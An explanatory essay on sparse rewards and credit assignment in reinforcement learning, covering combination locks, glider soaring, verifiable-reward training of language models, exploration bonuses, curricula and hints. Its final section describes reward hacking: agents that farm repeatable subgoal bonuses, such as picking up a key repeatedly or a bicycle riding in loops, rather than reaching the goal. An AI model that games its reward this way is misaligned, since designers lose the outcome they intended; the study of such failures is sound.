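An agent that chooses at random opens the lock with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. Half of its attempts end at the first choice, and the average attempt lasts about two choices.

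Now give the policy one parameter $\theta_i$ for each position, and let the probability of the correct choice there be $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$. The probability $J$ of opening the lock is the product of all 20 of these probabilities. Its slope in each parameter is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = J\,(1-p_i)$$

When every $p_i$ is one half, the slope is $2^{-21}$, or about 0.0000005. Even an algorithm that used the exact slope would learn very slowly. If each update adds the slope to the parameter, it takes about 108,000 updates to raise the chance of opening the lock from one in a million to two in a million. The slope then increases, and after about 129,000 more updates every choice reaches 90% accuracy and the lock opens in 12% of attempts.

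A real algorithm has to estimate the slope from attempts. A batch of 1,000 random attempts has a 99.9% chance of containing no successes. When that happens, every reward in the batch is zero, and so is the usual estimate of the slope.

The lock is an extreme case of a general rule. Let $R$ be the total reward from an attempt, and let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy makes the choices in trajectory $\tau$. The slope of the expected reward equals a covariance, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

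$$\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}\right| = \left|\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(R,\ \frac{\partial \log \pi(\tau)}{\partial \theta}\right)\right| \;\le\; \sigma_R\,\sigma_{\text{score}}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\text{score}}$ measure how much the reward and the derivative of $\log \pi(\tau)$ vary between attempts. If nearly every attempt gets the same reward, $\sigma_R$ is small, so the slope is normally small in every direction, however bad the policy is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that, for this reason, the variance of a reward model's scores matters as well as their accuracy. For the lock, $\sigma_R$ is about 0.001 and $\sigma_{\text{score}}$ is at most 0.5, so no slope can exceed 0.0005, and the true slope is a thousand times smaller.

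A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this problem if the reward is its only source of information. Suppose a lock's combination consists of 20 two-way choices, and a learner finds out only whether each attempt opened the lock. Each failure rules out at most one combination, so even a learner that never repeats an attempt needs about 524,000 attempts on average. With 30 choices, it needs more than 500 million. Theorists use such locks to prove that the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of a task.

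That limit no longer applies if the agent can use information besides the reward. An agent that sees where the lock reset knows that its last choice was wrong. It can correct that choice on the next attempt, and will open the lock within 21 attempts. The reward is as rare as before, but the agent no longer needs it to learn which choices are correct.

### Which decision earned the reward?

Once the lock opens for the first time, the agent improves quickly. Every choice in a successful attempt was correct, so the algorithm can safely make all 20 more likely. With the standard update for this policy and a step size of 1, the first success raises the accuracy of each choice from 50% to 62%. The second success takes about 13,000 more attempts on average, compared with a million for the first. After the third success, the lock opens about once in 220 attempts.

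Almost all of the lock's difficulty is therefore in reaching the reward for the first time. In other tasks, reward is plentiful but it is hard to work out which decisions earned it. Minsky calls this the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a different lock lets the agent make all 21 choices and gives a reward whenever at least 11 are correct. An agent choosing at random gets the reward half the time. But getting one particular choice right raises the chance of a reward only from 41% to 59%, because the result depends mostly on the other 20. The agent needs about 130 attempts before that difference reaches two standard errors.

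The problem gets worse as the number of decisions grows. Minsky imagined a task, such as winning a game of chess, that involves a million decisions, and asked whether each should get a millionth of the credit. If the majority rule applied to a million decisions, one correct decision would raise the chance of winning by only 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that effect would take more than six million games.

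He accepted that equal shares can work when the decisions are independent enough, but thought machines built this way were weak problem solvers. When decisions depend on one another in a hierarchy, he expected learning by small, safe increments to take a "fantastic" amount of time. He agreed with Allen Newell, who doubted that a win, loss or draw contains enough information to learn from and wanted to reward subgoals too.

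*Door Key* has both problems. An untrained agent rarely reaches the exit, and when it does, it may have taken 180 actions when 20 would have been enough. An algorithm that makes all 180 more likely also reinforces the detours. The useful actions stand out only after many successes with different detours.

### A learner that did worse than chance

An early program-writing machine shows how harmful these problems can be. R. M. Friedberg simulated a very simple computer and a learner that tried to write 64-instruction programs for it. A typical task was to compute the logical AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in a given place. The machine ran each program and recorded only whether it succeeded. A success made the instructions in that program more likely to appear in the same positions in later trials.

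The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times longer than expected by pure chance. The researchers attributed this partly to the mesa phenomenon, because changing one instruction at a time makes the steps too small.

A learner that makes small changes can do worse than a machine that learns nothing, because it tests almost the same program again and again, while a random generator writes a completely new program for every trial. Suppose the learner's current program fails because one of its 64 instructions puts the answer in the wrong place, and each trial replaces one instruction chosen at random. The learner will need 64 trials on average just to replace the faulty instruction, and it can't learn where the fault is from the failures before that.

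In a second paper, *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North changed the machine and compared it with versions that did not score instructions. They concluded that scoring individual instructions can aid learning. Minsky disagreed. Even after the changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine still did slightly worse than chance. He thought each change had helped only by making the search more random. Both sides may be right about their own comparison, since scoring could improve this machine without making it better than random guessing. The comparison with chance matters more to anyone deciding whether to use such a learner.

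Minsky thought the basic fault in Friedberg's machine was how it assigned credit. An instruction that stores a result is useful only if earlier instructions have computed the right result, so credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, such as subroutines. Friedberg's group had some success when they divided a problem into parts and solved them in order, but that method used no reinforcement.

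### One reward for a whole flight

In *Learning to Soar in Turbulent Environments* (2016), Reddy, Celani and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising columns of air, as birds do. Each flight lasted two and a half minutes. Once a second, the agent could adjust the glider's sideways tilt and the angle at which its wings met the air, so it made about 150 decisions per flight.

The agent's goal was to gain as much height as possible. It was first trained with the obvious reward, given at the end of the flight and based on the height gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground and zero otherwise. The agent failed to learn on flights of realistic length. Eligibility traces, which pass credit back to earlier decisions, did not help.

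Unlike the combination lock, this task gave the agent a reward at the end of every flight, and the amount varied from one flight to the next. But that single number combined the effects of all 150 decisions with those of the turbulence, which could lift or drop the glider whatever the agent did.

Reddy and colleagues then tried rewards at every step. The best reward was a weighted sum of the vertical speed and vertical acceleration of the surrounding air. With it, learning took a few hundred flights. The glider, which had been losing height, now spiralled upwards inside the rising air and almost never touched the ground.

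The new reward measures much the same thing as the old one, but in small pieces. A glider's rate of climb is the vertical speed of the air minus the speed at which the glider sinks through it. The vertical air speeds over a flight therefore add up to the height gained plus the height lost by sinking. The acceleration also shows immediately whether the glider is entering stronger or weaker lift, so the agent can connect a turn with its effect a second later, before another hundred decisions obscure it.

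Some tasks lack such a convenient measurement. A designer would need to know the combination already to reward each correct choice on the combination lock. Even for the glider, the researchers found the best reward by experiment and tested it in one simulated environment.

### When every answer fails

Language models have a similar problem when developers train them with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. In a common group-based method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.

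If one answer out of eight passes, the average reward is 1/8, so the algorithm makes the passing answer more likely with a weight of 7/8 and each failing answer less likely with a weight of 1/8. (Some versions rescale these weights.) If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all eight pass.

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers provides no signal is

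$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

| Chance that one answer passes | No signal from 8 answers | No signal from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |

Larger groups of answers help, but they take more compute, and the amount needed rises steeply for hard prompts. A model that solves a prompt once in 100 tries needs 69 answers for an even chance of at least one success. If it solves the prompt once in 10,000 tries, it needs about 6,900.

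The method works only because the model has already learnt a lot from text. A model that picked its words at random would almost never write a correct proof, so the rewards in nearly every group would all be zero.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) describes methods that reduce the wasted computation. DAPO samples more prompts than it needs and discards the groups of answers that produce no gradient. GRESO uses each prompt's history to set the probability of skipping it before the model writes any answers. SPEED-RL estimates each prompt's pass rate from a few samples and devotes most of the training budget to prompts of moderate difficulty.

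These methods make training more efficient, but the model still learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. It may learn to solve those prompts later if practice on easier ones improves a skill that both require. Yu and colleagues caution that focusing too much on the most useful data may weaken learning on unusual cases.

Even when an answer succeeds, the reward doesn't show which steps helped. Methods of this kind usually give every token in an answer the same weight, so if a solution contains a wrong step but still reaches the correct number, training makes the wrong step more likely along with the rest. Some researchers update the model only on the tokens where it was most uncertain, since these largely determine which way the reasoning goes. According to Yu and colleagues, this works as well as updating on every token and can work better, which suggests that many of the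 other tokens have little effect on whether an answer succeeds.

### Counting rewards does not measure difficulty

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) argue in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that how often a task offers a reward can be a misleading measure of how hard it is. They define reward density as the share of all possible transitions that earn more than the usual reward, which is normally zero. A task has sparse rewards if its density is above zero but very low.

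One test of this measure used a grid of 25 cells with one exit. The grid has 101 possible transitions, and three of them lead to the exit, so the density is 3/101, or about 0.0297. Disabling unrewarded transitions one at a time, up to four, eventually raised the density to 3/97, or about 0.0309, because fewer transitions remained. An agent that moved at random for 200,000 steps, with a limit of 12 to 14 steps per attempt, reached the exit less often as the density rose.

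That counterexample shows that higher density doesn't always make a task easier, even though the change in density was small. The combination lock is a more dramatic example. It has 20 positions with two choices each, and one of these 40 transitions earns a reward, so its density is 0.025. Suppose an error no longer resets the lock, and the agent can try again at the same position. The density is still 0.025, but a random agent now opens the lock after 40 choices on average instead of about 2.1 million. Density doesn't measure how likely the agent is to reach the rewarded transition.

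Molinghen and Lenaerts attribute much of the difficulty to essential steps that earn no reward. They define a bottleneck as a smallest possible set of transitions that the agent cannot avoid on the way from the start to the goal. If no transition in the set earns more than the usual reward, they say the bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics. Opening the door in *Door Key* is an example, because every successful agent has to do it and it earns no reward. Their definition is a little too narrow, because it counts only the smallest such sets. Picking up the key is just as essential, but if the agent can do it from several cells, it involves more transitions than opening the door, so it doesn't count as a bottleneck.

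One study of the effect used a cooperative game on a grid crossed by coloured laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass. An agent that walks into a beam of another colour dies, which ends the game with a one-point penalty. Agents get a point for collecting a gem or reaching an exit, but nothing for getting past a laser.

Researchers trained five algorithms on a map with four agents and three lasers. Three were general-purpose, and two, MASER and HAVEN, were designed to identify useful subgoals. In earlier work, two of the general-purpose algorithms, VDN and QMIX, could not complete this map. After 4 million training steps, MASER and HAVEN did no better than VDN. When the researchers added a reward for getting past the lasers, in a form meant to leave the best policy unchanged, all the methods they tested completed the map.

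Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN can find subgoals only if the subgoals already earn a reward. MASER, for instance, uses expected return to look for subgoals, so it is unlikely to choose crossing a laser as one until the agents have learnt that crossing leads to points.

The extra reward made rewards both more frequent and closer to the crossings, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. A second experiment, on a smaller map with two lasers, comes closer to separating them. The researchers rewarded each agent the first time it crossed each laser, after a delay of zero to four steps. They gave any outstanding rewards when time ran out, to keep the number of rewards comparable. Over 30 training runs for each delay, agents learnt better policies when the reward came sooner. Agents with no reward for crossing did clearly worse than those rewarded immediately.

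Four steps is a short delay compared with those in most tasks. In *Door Key*, an agent on the quickest route still needs eight more actions to reach the exit after opening the door, and an untrained agent is likely to need many more.

An agent may also forget skills it learned without reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts cite an argument by Ocana and colleagues about a task that rewards an agent only when it can both swim and climb. The agent might learn to swim out of something like curiosity, then forget how while learning to climb, because nothing has rewarded it for swimming. Ocana and colleagues did not test this, but it is plausible because neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on a new one.

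Molinghen and Lenaerts conclude that no existing method overcomes zero-incentive dynamics. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they trained only two subgoal methods, both on the same map. They also tried a method that looks for bottlenecks in a graph of the states the agents have visited. It worked very well with one agent, but its results were less certain with two and it failed with three, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. That failure matters less in *Door Key*, which has only one agent.

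## How can a learner reach a rare reward without changing the goal?

A designer who is satisfied with the exit reward in *Door Key* can keep it and change how the agent learns. The agent could practise on easier versions of the task, earn a temporary bonus for exploring, treat its failed attempts as successes at other goals, or start from a policy that imitates an expert. Each method aims to produce the first few successes, after which the original reward can guide learning.

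### Staged training

During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. He planned to reward the first swipe with food, but the pigeon didn't make one. Skinner then rewarded anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first just looking at the ball, and gradually required a closer resemblance. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around its box.

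Skinner called this method shaping. In reinforcement learning, the word now usually means adding rewards to the original signal, but Skinner stopped rewarding each earlier step as he raised the standard, so in the end only a proper swipe earned food. In *Door Key*, the designer could first reward the agent for facing the key, then only for picking it up, then only for opening the door, and finally only for reaching the exit, which is the original goal.

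Minsky recommended ordering the problems by difficulty. In his "training sequence", the machine can solve the first problem with the abilities it starts with, and each later problem with a simple combination of methods it has already learned. He saw only two alternatives: giving the machine advanced abilities at the start, or exploring on a scale found perhaps only in evolution. He also warned that a learner builds on its early abstractions and that replacing them later may be very difficult, so a badly chosen sequence can make later problems harder.

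One way to grade a task is to start the agent close to the goal and gradually move the start back. Take the lock with 20 two-way choices, where an agent choosing at random needs about a million attempts for its first success. Suppose the agent starts at the last position. It has an even chance of opening the lock, so it needs two attempts on average. Once it has learned that choice, the designer starts it one position earlier. Again only one choice is unknown, so the next success also takes two attempts on average. If the agent remembers every choice perfectly, the expected number of attempts for all 20 stages is

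$$\underbrace{2 + 2 + \dots + 2}_{20} = 40 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2}_{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

The costs of the stages add up instead of multiplying, because the agent never has to guess two unknown choices in the same attempt.

Real learners are less reliable. With the update rule used earlier for this lock, ten successes raise the accuracy of a choice from 50% to about 90%. Suppose the designer moves the start back after every ten successes, and no choice improves beyond 90%. By the last stage, the agent gets through the 19 choices it has already learned in only 13.5% of attempts. The whole procedure takes about 870 attempts, still far fewer than a million.

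The designer doesn't need to know the combination, but must be able to place the agent at any position. This is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot. The practice states must also resemble those the agent will later reach by itself. If an agent in *Door Key* practises beyond an open door but never learns to open it, it can't use what it learned in the far room. The final stage of training must therefore start the agent from its usual starting point.

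### Exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest kind depends on $N(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited state $s$:

$$r^{\text{total}} = r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the first visit to a state earns a bonus of 0.1, the hundredth 0.01 and the ten-thousandth 0.001. On the lock, an agent that can see its position gets the largest bonuses for positions it rarely reaches, so it can learn the first choice, then the second, and so on, before it has ever opened the lock. If it can't see its position, the bonus gives it no such guidance.

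Counting works badly when the agent observes the world through a camera, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. One alternative is to train a network to predict the next observation and use its error as the bonus. The error is usually large in unfamiliar places and shrinks with experience. Minsky proposed a similar extra reward for novel predictions in 1961 and expected it to produce "a sort of curiosity".

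Prediction error fails as a measure of novelty when something stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it. The standard example is a television showing random static. The network can never predict the next image, so the agent can keep earning a bonus by watching. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested a version of this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the goal. Minsky's proposal might have avoided this problem, because he wanted to reward novel predictions that turned out to be right, and nobody can correctly predict static.

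A bonus that never fades also changes the objective, because it works like a constant added to every step. If watching static keeps earning an agent in *Door Key* 0.02 per step, the best policy is to watch until there is just enough time left to reach the exit. The count-based bonus with $\beta = 0.1$ removes this incentive as states become familiar, since it falls to 0.01 after 100 visits, which is too little to make delay worthwhile. However, a bonus can also fade before the agent finds the real reward, leaving the agent with only zeros to learn from again.

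### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers long used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to test exploration. The player has to climb ladders, avoid a rolling skull and fetch a key before earning the first points, and random moves almost never achieve this. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network, which explored mainly by taking random actions, scored 0, compared with about 4,400 for a professional games tester.

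Marc Bellemare and colleagues then extended the count-based bonus to images, using a statistical model to estimate how familiar each screen was. Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so chance events in the game can't make its output impossible to predict.

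Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained an agent from a single human demonstration by starting it near the end of the demonstration, then moving the starting point earlier. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore, which saves promising states, returns to them and explores from there.

| Year | Method | Score | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Deep Q-network | 0 | Random actions finding points |
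| 2016 | Count-based bonus for images | about 3,700 | Unfamiliar screens leading to points |
| 2018 | Random network distillation | about 8,200 | Unfamiliar screens leading to points |
| 2018 | Moving back through a demonstration | 74,500 | A human demonstration and the ability to restore saved states |
| 2019 | Go-Explore | over 43,000 | The ability to restore saved states |
| 2019 | Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | over 650,000 | Restored states, plus information such as the player's position and room |

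The score of 74,500 comes from a single agent, while most of the other scores are averages, so the table is not a strict ranking. Still, the largest gains in it came from methods that could restore a saved state. Restoring a state is easy in an Atari emulator, but a robot can't return to the moment before it dropped a glass.

### Learning from failure in hindsight

An agent that misses its target still reaches some other state. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an agent on such failures as examples of how to reach the states where they ended. The policy takes a target as an extra input, so the same agent can learn to reach many states.

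Suppose the designer tells an agent in *Door Key* to reach the exit and allows it only five actions. The agent ends at cell C, in the first room.

| Action | Cell afterwards | Reward if the target is the exit | Reward if the target is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | A | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left | A | 0 | 0 |
| Step forward | B | 0 | 0 |
| Turn right | B | 0 | 0 |
| Step forward | C | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm stores the attempt twice, once with each target. The first copy contains no reward. The second is a success with a return of $0.99^4$, or about 0.96, and the agent learns from it how to reach C. As the agent learns to reach more cells, its attempts at the exit end closer to it. The reward for reaching the exit never changes, and after training the designer gives the agent only that target.

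Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a row of switches. Each action flipped one switch, and the agent had to produce a given pattern. A standard algorithm failed with more than 13 switches, but with relabelling it handled 50, which have about $10^{15}$ possible patterns.

To use relabelling, the designer must be able to state the goal as a condition on the outcome and check that condition for any target. The actions must also have the same effects whatever the target is, and the algorithm must be able to learn from actions the agent chose while pursuing a different target. Moving a block to a given place meets these requirements, but answering a maths question usually doesn't. If the right answer is 12 and a model answers 17, its reasoning is rarely a good solution to some other question whose answer is 17.

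The outcomes that the agent reaches by accident must also lead towards the one that the designer wants. If every failed attempt in *Door Key* ends in the first room with the door locked, relabelling teaches the agent to move around that room. It doesn't teach the agent to open the door until some attempt opens it. Relabelling can also wrongly credit the agent's actions for an outcome caused by chance, such as when a gust of wind carries a drone to a rooftop.

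### Demonstrations and pretraining

Copying an expert can give a learner Minsky's "advanced resources" before reinforcement learning starts. In the lock example, if imitation raises the accuracy of each choice from 50% to 80%, the chance of getting all 20 right rises from about one in a million to $0.8^{20}$, or about one in 87. The agent then succeeds often enough to learn from the original reward.

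Pretraining on text does the same for language models. In both cases the designer can keep the original reward, and the learner can eventually surpass the examples it copied.

Imitation teaches the agent what to do in the situations the examples cover. If an expert always walks straight to the key, an agent that takes a wrong turn has no example to follow, because the expert never went there. Copying one expert too closely can also make the agent vary its behaviour so little that it never tries a better route.

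### Language models that never succeed

Training on verifiable rewards gives no signal when all of a model's answers to a problem fail. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that this is common. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with four billion parameters, 32 attempts at each of about 17,000 maths problems, and it solved fewer than half. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for all 156 steps.

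A few failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts. The model will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, but there is a 66% chance that all eight answers in a group of eight are wrong.

One response is dynamic sampling, which discards problems that give no signal and draws new ones until the training batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) introduced it mainly because the number of problems the model solved every time kept growing during training. The developers added several techniques one after another to a 32-billion-parameter model. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. A different order might have changed the gain.

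*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, reports that dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy and made training use considerably more compute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the method also does little for the hardest problems, because its filter usually discards them. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and generates 16 answers to it, as in the original experiments, there is an 85% chance that every answer will be wrong and the problem will be discarded.

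Exploration bonuses have not solved the problem either. A common bonus for language models rewards entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. But choosing tokens more randomly seldom produces a new line of reasoning. When Qu and colleagues added such a bonus, the model solved about as many hard problems as it did without one, and its choice of tokens became uncontrollably random.

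### Partial credit and easier problems

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used staged rewards to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming puzzles it had never solved in 128 attempts. The puzzles came from a game about sorting robots, which the researchers rewrote in a new notation so that the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no progress.

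They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. They then switched to the original reward, which is 1 only if the program passes all the tests. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

As with Skinner's pigeon, the final stage dropped the partial reward and restored the real goal. The method depends on partial success leading towards complete success. On a harder family of puzzles from the same game, the partial reward rose slightly and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

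Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, kept the reward fixed and changed the problems. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of the connections in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never earned a reward on it with any of four training methods. Two of those methods estimate the value of individual reasoning steps by letting a model continue from each step and counting successes, so if every continuation fails, the steps get no signal either.

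The same basic algorithm learned to solve the hard version when half the training problems had five branches of five nodes. Problems with two branches of five nodes didn't help; the model learned to check only two branches before answering. Neither did problems with five branches of two nodes, where the model could look up the answer directly and never learned to turn back from a dead end. A mixture of the hard problems and all three easier types also worked, so the designer didn't have to know in advance which type would help.

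However, when Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 maths problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, adding easier problems reduced its success on the hard ones. They attribute this to interference, in which training mostly improves performance on problems that already earn rewards and may hold back progress on the rest.

The two results are compatible if the benefit of practice depends on how closely the problems are related. All the network problems need the same search procedure, while a set of competition problems needs many different methods. In a small experiment that paired one hard maths problem with one easy one, Qu and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem slowed learning more than a closely related one. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that practice on recognising patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involved patterns,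 but practice on numerical puzzles of similar difficulty did not. Minsky's rule that each problem should build on methods from earlier ones explains these results better than difficulty alone.

### Supplying part of the solution

A hint can bring a language model closer to the goal, much as starting an agent near the end of the lock does. If someone supplies the lock's first 15 choices, an untrained agent has a one-in-32 chance of getting the other five right.

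Qu and colleagues gave the model hints taken from solutions written by people or other sources. Each hint was the shortest opening section of a solution that led to at least one success, or a short random one if no section they tried worked. The model had to complete the solution itself, and the reward still depended only on the final answer. Half of the hard training prompts included a hint. The table shows how often the trained models solved the hard problems without hints.

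| Training problems | Success per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| 256 hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |

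In the first row, the initial success rate was very low but not zero, which is why training on the hard problems alone could work. Hints helped most when there were many easy problems. Part of that gain may have come from the extra hinted prompts, which made hard problems a larger share of the training. The success rates in the table are for the problems used in training. On new problems from HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, hints raised the success rate per attempt from 37.0% to 40.5% when training included about 1,000 easy problems.

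Practice with hints helps even when the hints are gone. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that the model often goes back over the hint while reasoning, and so learns to succeed from points it could also reach unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as the explanation predicts.

Training a model to imitate the same solutions in full was much less effective, and it solved the hard problems in only 2.0% of attempts. The researchers think the human solutions differed too much from the model's own way of reasoning. Hints avoid that problem, but they work only if a solution already exists and the model can continue it.

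### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards can give a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts.

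Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. To check whether the starting models were just guessing, they looked at the hardest problems that one of them solved in a set of school maths questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer contained sound reasoning. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on answers from a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning.

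The lack of signal from groups in which every attempt fails helps to explain this result. If a model solves a problem in even one of eight training attempts, it will probably solve it at least once in 256. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, only problems with no successes in the group leave meaningful room to improve the 256-attempt success rate. The model learns nothing from those problems in ordinary training, and dynamic sampling discards them.

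Sun and colleagues offer the robot puzzles as a counterexample, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving all the test problems. If they made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, the starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.02%. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that prolonged training improved performance on puzzles the starting model solved poorly.

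The disagreement depends partly on how many attempts an agent is allowed when it is tested for an ability. An agent that chooses at random has a 63% chance of opening the 20-choice lock within 1,048,576 attempts, but few people would say it knows the combination. For this reason, Yue and colleagues use realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. By the 128-attempt standard, the results on the robot puzzles do show a new ability.

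The two studies also tested different kinds of training. Yue and colleagues mostly examined existing models trained with rewards for correct final answers, while Sun and colleagues designed a sequence of rewards to get past the initial rewards of zero. The evidence suggests that ordinary training mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and that staged training can sometimes bring new solutions within reach, though we can't tell from one family of puzzles how often this happens.

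Sun and colleagues also tested how far newly trained skills carry over. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, a task it could occasionally do at the start. It then solved 60% to 70% of new problems that combined skills it had practised separately, compared with almost none before training. But its success rate stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly.

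## Why can rewarding subgoals lead away from the goal?

All the methods in the last section end with the original reward. A designer who can't stage the task or find an expert to copy may instead reward the steps that lead to the exit, such as picking up the key. The idea is as old as the field. Newell proposed breaking the problem of chess into goals and subgoals, so that each game would give a program many small successes and failures to learn from. Minsky quotes this proposal with "complete agreement".

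Newell's machine reinforces a subgoal only if it achieves the goal that the subgoal serves, and inhibits the subgoal otherwise. It does this by strengthening or weakening the rule that generated the subgoal, so a rule that keeps generating useless subgoals loses influence. In *Door Key*, such a machine would strengthen the rule "get the key first" after an escape and weaken it after a failure. A fixed bonus for picking up the key, by contrast, rewards the agent whether or not it then escapes.

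A bonus that depends on reaching the exit is as rare as the exit reward, so it gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from. Newell's scheme can avoid this problem by nesting goals. Getting the key is itself a goal, with facing the key as a subgoal, and an untrained agent achieves small goals like these fairly often.

Minsky also described a machine that learns which signals have usually come just before a reward from the Trainer, and then treats those signals as rewards. If still earlier signals can become rewards in the same way, the machine may learn to handle chains of subproblems. But he saw a risk of runaway feedback, and warned that the machine's values "may drift to a non-adaptive condition".

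Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding subgoals, though tempting when the main reward is sparse, can produce behaviour very different from what the designer intended, and that the agent may never achieve the overall goal. The risk depends largely on whether the agent can collect the same bonus more than once.

### A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly

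Suppose the agent in *Door Key* can also drop the key, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for each pickup. An agent facing the key can pick it up, drop it and pick it up again, which earns the bonus on every second action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, this is worth

$$0.2\,(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 10.05$$

Picking up the key once and leaving is worth at most 1.2, even if the exit is right next to the key. On the usual map, where the agent needs 14 more actions after the pickup, it is worth 1.07. The best policy is therefore to stay beside the key forever.

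A time limit doesn't solve the problem. When 15 actions remain, the agent has just enough time to take the key to the exit, which is worth 1.07, but eight more pickups are worth 1.49. With a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the pickups in those last 15 actions are worth only 0.75, and leaving is worth 0.97. The agent then picks up the key repeatedly until 15 actions remain, and leaves. A designer who checked only whether the agent escapes would see it succeed every time. The incentive to repeat the pickup disappears only when the bonus is below about 0.018.

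*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek et al., 2022) compared one-time and repeatable bonuses in a small version of Pacman, where the agent wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it. The reward was 10 for winning and −10 for losing, and the researchers varied the other rewards. The table shows how often the agent won after different amounts of training.

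| Extra rewards | 500 games | 1,000 games | 2,500 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 for each pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 for each pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 for each pellet and 1 for each step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

A player has to stay alive to win, so survival looks like a reasonable subgoal, but rewarding it at every step adds a positive constant to the reward until the game ends. The player can eat each pellet only once, so the reward for pellets runs out as the player approaches victory, while the reward for survival continues. An agent given the survival reward focused on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it.

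The best-known historical case is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep its balance and ride to a distant goal. They added an extra reward that seemed reasonable, but the agent rode in a loop and collected it repeatedly.

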